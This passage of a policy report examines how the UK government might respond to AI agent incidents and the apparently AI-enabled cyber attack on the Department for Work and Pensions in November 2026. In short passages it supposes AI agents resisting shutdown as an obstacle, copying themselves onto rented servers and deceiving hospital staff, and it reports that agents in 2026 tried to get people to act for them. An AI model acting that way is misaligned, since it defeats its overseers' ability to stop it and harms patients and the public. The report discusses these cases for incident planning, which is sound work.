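Ministers have so far relied on companies to cooperate. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August, when AISI disclosed its incident, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law. In his October speech he said the government would legislate wherever necessary. The voluntary approach has worked quite well for testing. Westminster Brief recorded a minister telling peers in June that AISI had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before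 their release. A company that wants a good relationship with the government has good reason to share a new product, but it may be less willing to cooperate when its agent is causing damage and its lawyers are worried about liability.

Serious objections apply to the three proposed powers, though not equally. Much of the leading AI industry is American, so a British order might reach a company's London office and its British customers but not the servers where the agent is running. In his speech, Narayan made the related point that companies were openly distributing increasingly capable models. An order to the developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

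Restricting access to a model could also harm its legitimate users. A hospital might be using the same model to read scans, and the NCSC or a security firm might be using it to search for the agent. An order to switch it off across the country could do more damage than the original fault. A government could also misuse the power, for instance by restricting a model during an election because it was spreading embarrassing claims.

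These are reasons to limit the power to restrict access, perhaps to one named model for a few days, with a court able to overturn the order quickly. They are much weaker reasons to limit a power to demand information. In the first hours, responders would need to know which model the agent uses, what its operator told it to do, where it is running and how to stop it. A developer could answer most of these questions without harming any customer, and could mark the answers as confidential.

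Narayan also said in his speech that Parliament's early laws to protect factory children achieved little because nobody could enforce them until it created a small inspectorate in 1833. The same argument applies to any power to direct an AI company. If Parliament passed the law without the government building the incident team, ministers would have authority over the company but wouldn't know what to order. The team would still be useful without the law, because many developers would cooperate.

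### When there is no attacker

The NCSC is the obvious body to call when an agent breaks into a network, but it is less clear that it should lead the response if nobody directed the agent to do so. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI thought its incident pointed to a shift in risk, because harm could arise without anyone deliberately misusing a model.

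Victims need much the same help whether or not an attacker directed the AI agent. If an agent enters a hospital's servers by mistake, someone still has to find and remove it and restore staff access to records, which the NCSC and private security firms know how to do. The July incidents also support the case for a cyber body, since AISI, despite its many AI experts, needed the NCSC's help to secure its test environment.

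Responders need less intelligence from GCHQ in an AI agent incident, because the developer or operator may be willing to explain what the agent was for. It is harder to predict how the agent will react. It might stop if its operator sends a new instruction, or it might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to its task. AISI's researchers could help predict this, as they may have studied the same model for months.

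The quickest remedy could also be different. If the agent depends on a model running on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off its access without touching any of the machines the agent has entered. If the agent has its own copy of a downloaded model, this won't work, and responders have to clear networks one by one. Someone has to find out which case it is in the first few minutes, which mostly requires knowledge of AI.

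AISI could reasonably lead on the model and the NCSC on the networks, but they might disagree. For example, the NCSC might want to disconnect infected machines at once, while AISI might fear that this would prompt the agent to move elsewhere. The plan should name one official to settle such disagreements. An NCSC official would be the better choice in most cases because the NCSC has experience of running incidents, but that official should be required to hear AISI's advice first.

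AISI should not lead when one of its own tests is the cause. In July it investigated itself and published the results, which was reasonable because nobody had come to harm. If a test did real damage, victims would want an investigator from outside AISI, and preferably from outside the Cabinet Office too.

### When the harm is outside computer networks

Some AI emergencies would involve no break-in at all. The government has already recognised one kind by putting biosecurity beside agent incidents in the £115 million. In these invented examples, the NCSC's knowledge would help to different degrees:

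| What happens | Who best understands the harm | What the NCSC could add |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself onto rented servers and slows down bank payments | The developer, AISI and the banks | Finding the copies and removing them |
| An agent with no access to hospital systems persuades staff to cancel deliveries of medicine | The hospitals, police and AISI | Tracing the messages |
| A faulty update makes a diagnostic tool miss strokes in 60 hospitals | Doctors, the manufacturer and the medicines regulator | Ruling out sabotage |
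| A group uses a model to help it make a dangerous virus | Public health scientists and counter-terrorism police | Protecting evidence on computers |

The example of an agent deceiving hospital staff is plausible, because some of the agents in the 2026 incidents tried to get real people to act for them. Every network in the example would be working normally, so if the hospitals called the NCSC first, its staff could spend hours looking for an intrusion that never happened.

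The diagnostic tool is probably the most likely of the four, and it may not look like an AI emergency at first. Doctors would notice a worrying number of missed strokes, and the health department would lead the response because patients were suffering. It would need AISI or the manufacturer to explain why the tool had changed, and would need the NCSC only to check whether anyone had tampered with it.

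It would therefore be a mistake to make either the NCSC or AISI the technical lead for every AI emergency. The lead department for the harm could choose its main technical adviser, as it would in a flood or an epidemic, and AISI could join whenever a model's behaviour was part of the problem. But it is not always clear in the first hours what sort of harm an AI system is causing, and someone has to take the first call. The NCSC is the best available choice because it already takes incident reports and has procedures for passing them on. It would need a short list of questions to identify problems that aren't cyber attacks, and an AISI duty officer it could reach by phone.

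## The cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026

In late November 2026, an attacker tried to get into the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits and spends more than any other British department. Ministers believe the attacker used AI tools. The investigation is still open, and most public information comes from official statements and press reports in the first week, so some of it may be wrong.

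### From the first alarm to partial recovery

- Thursday 26 November: the DWP detected the attack at night, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026), and began taking services offline.
- Friday 27 November, 8:11 am: the DWP (2026) announced that it had taken some online services down as a precaution. Staff got their internal systems back that day but the public portal stayed down, as ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026) reported from The Guardian.
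- Saturday 28 November: the DWP confirmed that this was a deliberate attack, which it described as an attempt to gain unauthorised access.
- Sunday 29 November: the Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, warned on Sky News that attacks on departments might become more frequent, according to The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks amid DWP hack* (2026).
- Monday 30 November: the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI had enabled the attack. He also announced an investigation and two reviews.
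- Wednesday 2 December: the online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was running again after six days. Online services for pensions and for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).
- Thursday 3 December: claimants were told to expect Universal Credit access to come and go, as Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*.

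The latest official account is a written answer of 7 December, UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), in which the minister Lilian Greenwood confirmed that self-employed people could again report their earnings online. She did not say whether the pension and disability services had returned. On 3 December, in another answer with the same title (UK Parliament, 2026), she had told an MP that the department had not estimated the cost.

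Accounts differ on when the DWP first noticed suspicious activity. Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*, dated it to the evening before Thursday's shutdown. That would mean the department waited for hours, perhaps most of a day, before disconnecting anything. ABC News and Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) both dated it to Thursday night. The later time is better supported and would mean the DWP acted quickly. The investigation should settle this, because a fast attacker could do a lot of damage in the extra hours.

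### What happened to claimants

The shutdown cut off 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants from their online journals, the accounts they use to report changes and exchange messages with the department. It also disrupted new claims, changes to existing claims and Tell Us Once, a service for reporting a death to several public bodies at once.

The payment system kept working, and the DWP said throughout that it was paying regular benefits and pensions as normal. The department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, according to Inquisitr, so a two-day outage would have affected about 5 million payments.

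The word "regular" matters because someone who lost a job that week and could not submit a claim had no regular payment to receive. Some existing claimants also reported late or missing money, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), a brief second-hand summary that gives no number. The charity Citizens Advice published guidance on missing payments, backdated claims and avoiding sanctions, which are benefit cuts for breaking the rules (*If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack, from Citizens Advice*). The guidance covers problems advisers expected, but does not give the number of people affected.

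The DWP had a manual fallback for at least one group, self-employed claimants, who must report their income and expenses every month before the department can work out what to pay them. While the website was down, they reported at a jobcentre or by phone when a case manager called them. Greenwood described the shutdown as part of "well-rehearsed plans". That is the department's own judgement, but continued payments give it some support. By contrast, the NHS had not tested its plan locally before WannaCry.

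The department has also promised that nobody will lose money for failing to do something online while the services were down. To keep that promise, it will have to correct individual cases, which may take much longer than restoring the website.

Officials have found no evidence that the attacker took personal data, though some of the affected systems held it. That finding could change. After criminals attacked the Legal Aid Agency in 2025, the government said for a time that the stolen records dated from 2007 onwards. In October 2026, more than a year after the attack, Sackman (2026) told Parliament in *Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident* that some were older, and that the earliest verified so far dated from 1978.

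### Who took which role

| Person or body | Known part in the response |
|---|---|
| DWP | Took its systems offline, kept payments going and restored services |
| Pat McFadden, Work and Pensions Secretary | Spoke for the department in public and in the Commons |
| NCSC | Helped the DWP to investigate and recover |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) | Worked with the DWP and the NCSC on both tasks |
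| Andy Burnham, Prime Minister | Told MPs about the use of AI, ordered an investigation and requested two reviews |
| Cabinet Secretary | Responsible for commissioning the review of all departments' cyber defences |

This division follows the normal British pattern, in which a civil department is politically responsible and specialists from an intelligence agency help it. The Foreign Secretary, who answers for the NCSC, does not appear in the DWP's first notice or in the Prime Minister's Office statement of 30 November.

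It is unclear from the public statements whether Cabinet Office officials coordinated other departments during the first weekend or became involved mainly through the reviews. The Cabinet Office would normally support the response when government services fail and no other department leads, but here the DWP could lead its own response.

It is unclear whether COBR met. The DWP's first notice, the Prime Minister's Office statement and *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) do not mention a meeting. But the government does not always announce COBR meetings, and officials can meet without ministers. An attack on a service that millions of people use could plausibly have justified a meeting, even though payments continued.

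The same sources do not mention military aid, so it is unknown whether the DWP requested any. If military cyber specialists did help, they could have come through the NCSC's agreement with the Ministry of Defence, in which case the published figures may not include them.

### The 600 extra telephone staff

Six hundred staff reportedly went to work on the DWP's helplines. Bureau of AI called them civil servants on secondment, which suggests that they normally did other work and is the clearest sign of where extra people came from. Faisal wrote only that the department had drafted in an extra 600 staff.

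Neither account identifies the departments they came from. They may all have worked for the DWP already, since it has many staff who know the benefits system. The figure is plausible but comes from two secondary sources, and it does not show that other departments sent people.

If the report is right, the DWP drew the staff it most urgently needed from the civil service. A request for soldiers to answer telephones would probably have failed the military aid rules because civilian staff were available. Civil servants were also better suited to the work, because many callers would have wanted to know about a claim or a missing payment, and a soldier with a day's training could have done little more than take a message.

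### What the government said about AI

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the attacker's speed and behaviour indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he went further, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack".

McFadden told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools. The Prime Minister's Office was more cautious that day, saying in a statement that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI tools.

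These versions give the same probable answer with different degrees of certainty. Burnham offered no new evidence between the two statements, so he may have just been shortening his earlier sentence when he said "confirming". The cautious version is safer to rely on until the investigation reports.

As Martin pointed out, the government had not disclosed which body made the assessment as of 1 December. The NCSC is the obvious candidate because it was investigating the attack and has the expertise. But McFadden attributed the belief to his own department, and the DWP mentioned "specialist cyber experts" without naming their employer. The assessment could have come from GC3, the DWP's security team, a private company or several of them together.

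The only published evidence of AI involvement is the attack's speed and nature. Speed alone proves little, since WannaCry spread around the world within a day in 2017 without AI. The attack's nature could be more revealing. For example, an attacker that quickly tried different methods, adjusting each one to what it had just found, would look more like an AI agent than a fixed program. Officials have not said whether they saw such behaviour.

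There are general reasons to find the assessment believable. According to Martin, the NCSC reported shortly before the attack that AI-assisted cyber attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were mostly using familiar weaknesses. In *Cyber chief*, its November warning, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. An old government system is the sort of target the NCSC was warning about, but nobody has said how the attacker reached the DWP.

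The government was more careful over WannaCry. It waited months before blaming North Korea, named the NCSC as its source and gave a level of confidence. Ministers had some reason to speak sooner this time, because identifying a tool is different from identifying a culprit and less diplomatically sensitive. They could still have said which body made the assessment and how confident it was without helping the attacker.

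Burnham did not say whether "AI-enabled" meant that a person had used a chatbot to write part of the code or that an AI agent had carried out the attack with little direction. The first would be an ordinary cyber attack by a more productive criminal, which the NCSC is well equipped to handle. In the second case, the AI Security Institute and the agent's developer would have much more to contribute, but the DWP named only the NCSC and GC3 as its partners.

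### An unusually simple case for leadership

The DWP was both the victim and the department responsible for the consequences. It owned the systems, employed the people who ran them and knew which payments had to continue. It could disconnect its own website without permission, and the NCSC did not need a power to order it to do so.

The response to WannaCry was much harder to lead because the attack hit dozens of hospital trusts, each with its own managers and computers. The DWP case shows no confusion like that of May 2017, but this is only weak evidence that the government has become better at deciding who should lead, because there were few plausible candidates this time.

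The DWP could also shut down its systems as a precaution more safely than a hospital could. Taking down a benefits website causes hardship, but people can still telephone or visit a jobcentre, and existing payments can go out without claimants logging in. A hospital cannot disconnect equipment as freely while a patient depends on it. The DWP's shutdown therefore shows how quickly an organisation can act when it controls the affected systems and has a manual fallback. It does not show how quickly Britain could contain an attack across many organisations.

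McFadden also had unusual experience for the job. Westminster Brief recorded that in June 2025, when he was a Cabinet Office minister, he told MPs about the transfer of responsibility for government cyber security to DSIT. He knew the system from the centre of government before he had to use it from a department, and the next minister to face an attack may not have that experience.

By Monday, Burnham had become the most prominent voice on the attack. This was reasonable because the threat was to the whole government and he was already due to face the Liaison Committee. But it risked some confusion, because the Prime Minister and the department's own minister described the evidence with different degrees of certainty. The difference between "suggested" and "confirming" did no obvious harm while the websites were down as a precaution, but it could have affected a decision about whether to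 disconnect other departments.

The most useful evidence about leadership is still private. The public does not know who decided to disconnect the systems, whether NCSC staff agreed, or whether the shutdown stopped the attacker or came after the attempt had failed. It is also unclear whether GCHQ intelligence helped. If it did, that would support keeping the NCSC inside GCHQ, but if the response relied only on the DWP's own logs, a civil agency could have managed it equally well.

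### How the government protects its own networks

Each department is responsible for securing its own systems, with help from central bodies. The current scheme comes from the Government Cyber Action Plan, which ministers announced on 6 January 2026 (UK Parliament, *Government Cyber Action Plan*, 2026).

At the start of the plan, the government admitted that it could not meet its earlier target of protecting all government organisations against known weaknesses and methods of attack by 2030. It called the risk to the public sector "critically high" and acknowledged that its approach over several years had been flawed.

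Ministers explained the urgency by citing the attacks on the Legal Aid Agency and on Synnovis, a company that provides pathology services to the NHS. The Synnovis attack delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures, and contributed to a patient's death.

Two central bodies have different jobs under this system:

- GC3 deals with threats and incidents. It brings together information from departments and the NCSC, so that an intruder's methods in one department can serve as a warning to the others.
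- The Government Cyber Unit deals mainly with improvement. It is meant to give departments clearer direction on security and keep track of whether they are reducing their risks.

The NCSC advises the whole country, so it can't give all its attention to government as GC3 can. A useful question for GC3 in November was whether the DWP's attacker was also inside other departments. On Friday 27 November, Downing Street said there was no evidence of this. But less than a day is a short time to search the whole of government, and a lack of evidence might only mean that some departments could not see what was happening on their networks.

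The plan is also relevant to accidents. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a speaker discussing the plan argued that a failure of digital systems causes immediate harm whether or not anyone intended it. On that view, GC3 could help a department whose systems had been damaged by a runaway AI agent without first establishing that a crime had occurred.

It is less clear which minister is now in charge of this work. DSIT was responsible before the reorganisation of July 2026, which moved cyber security policy to DCMS. The DWP and the Prime Minister's Office did not say who now answers for GC3 or the Government Cyber Unit. Staff can keep working through such a reorganisation, but a department that refuses to spend money on security is easier to challenge when everyone knows which minister will make the challenge.

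### The investigation and the two reviews

The Prime Minister's Office announced three pieces of work:

- an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack
- an expert-led review by the DWP, to find lessons for the rest of government
- a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, which the Cabinet Secretary would commission.

Martin could not see how the investigation differed from what normally happens after such an incident. The NCSC and GC3 were already investigating with the DWP. An order from the Prime Minister might give the work more staff and a faster timetable, but the announcement included no deadline and named no one to lead it.

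The DWP would be examining its own decisions in its review, which is awkward. Outside experts could make up for this if they had access to the evidence and could publish criticism. The government has not said who these experts will be, or promised to publish their findings. It is sensible to keep the weakness secret until the DWP has fixed it, but the government could publish the timeline, the decisions and the reasons for them much sooner.

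The review of all departments could be the most valuable, since the attacker may have used a weakness that other departments share. Senior officials would find it hard to ignore the Cabinet Secretary's request for information. But the January plan had already found serious weaknesses across government, and another list of them would add little. The review would be more useful if it tested whether each department could disconnect its systems at night and keep essential services going the next morning, as the DWP apparently did.

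The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill still leaves out government services. It would place legal duties on hospitals, energy companies and data centres that ministers have not yet accepted for departments like the DWP.

### The National Cyber Action Plan

The National Cyber Action Plan, easily confused with the Government Cyber Action Plan, covers the defence of the wider economy, including businesses and the public, against hostile states and criminals.

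Ministers first intended to publish the National Cyber Action Plan as a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025. It was close to publication in July 2026 but was held back when the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, resigned. The next date was mid-November, and officials then began aiming for 9 December. The attack did not cause that last delay, because Martin (2026) reported it in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* on 26 November, hours before the DWP detected the attack.

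The plan had not appeared by 3 December, when the Cabinet Office announced one of the plan's measures in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Schools, councils and hospitals will not be allowed to pay ransoms. The ban is meant to make them less profitable targets, but a hospital that can't restore its own records could no longer pay as a last resort. It would depend even more on its backups and on how quickly the NCSC, private firms or possibly the armed forces could help.
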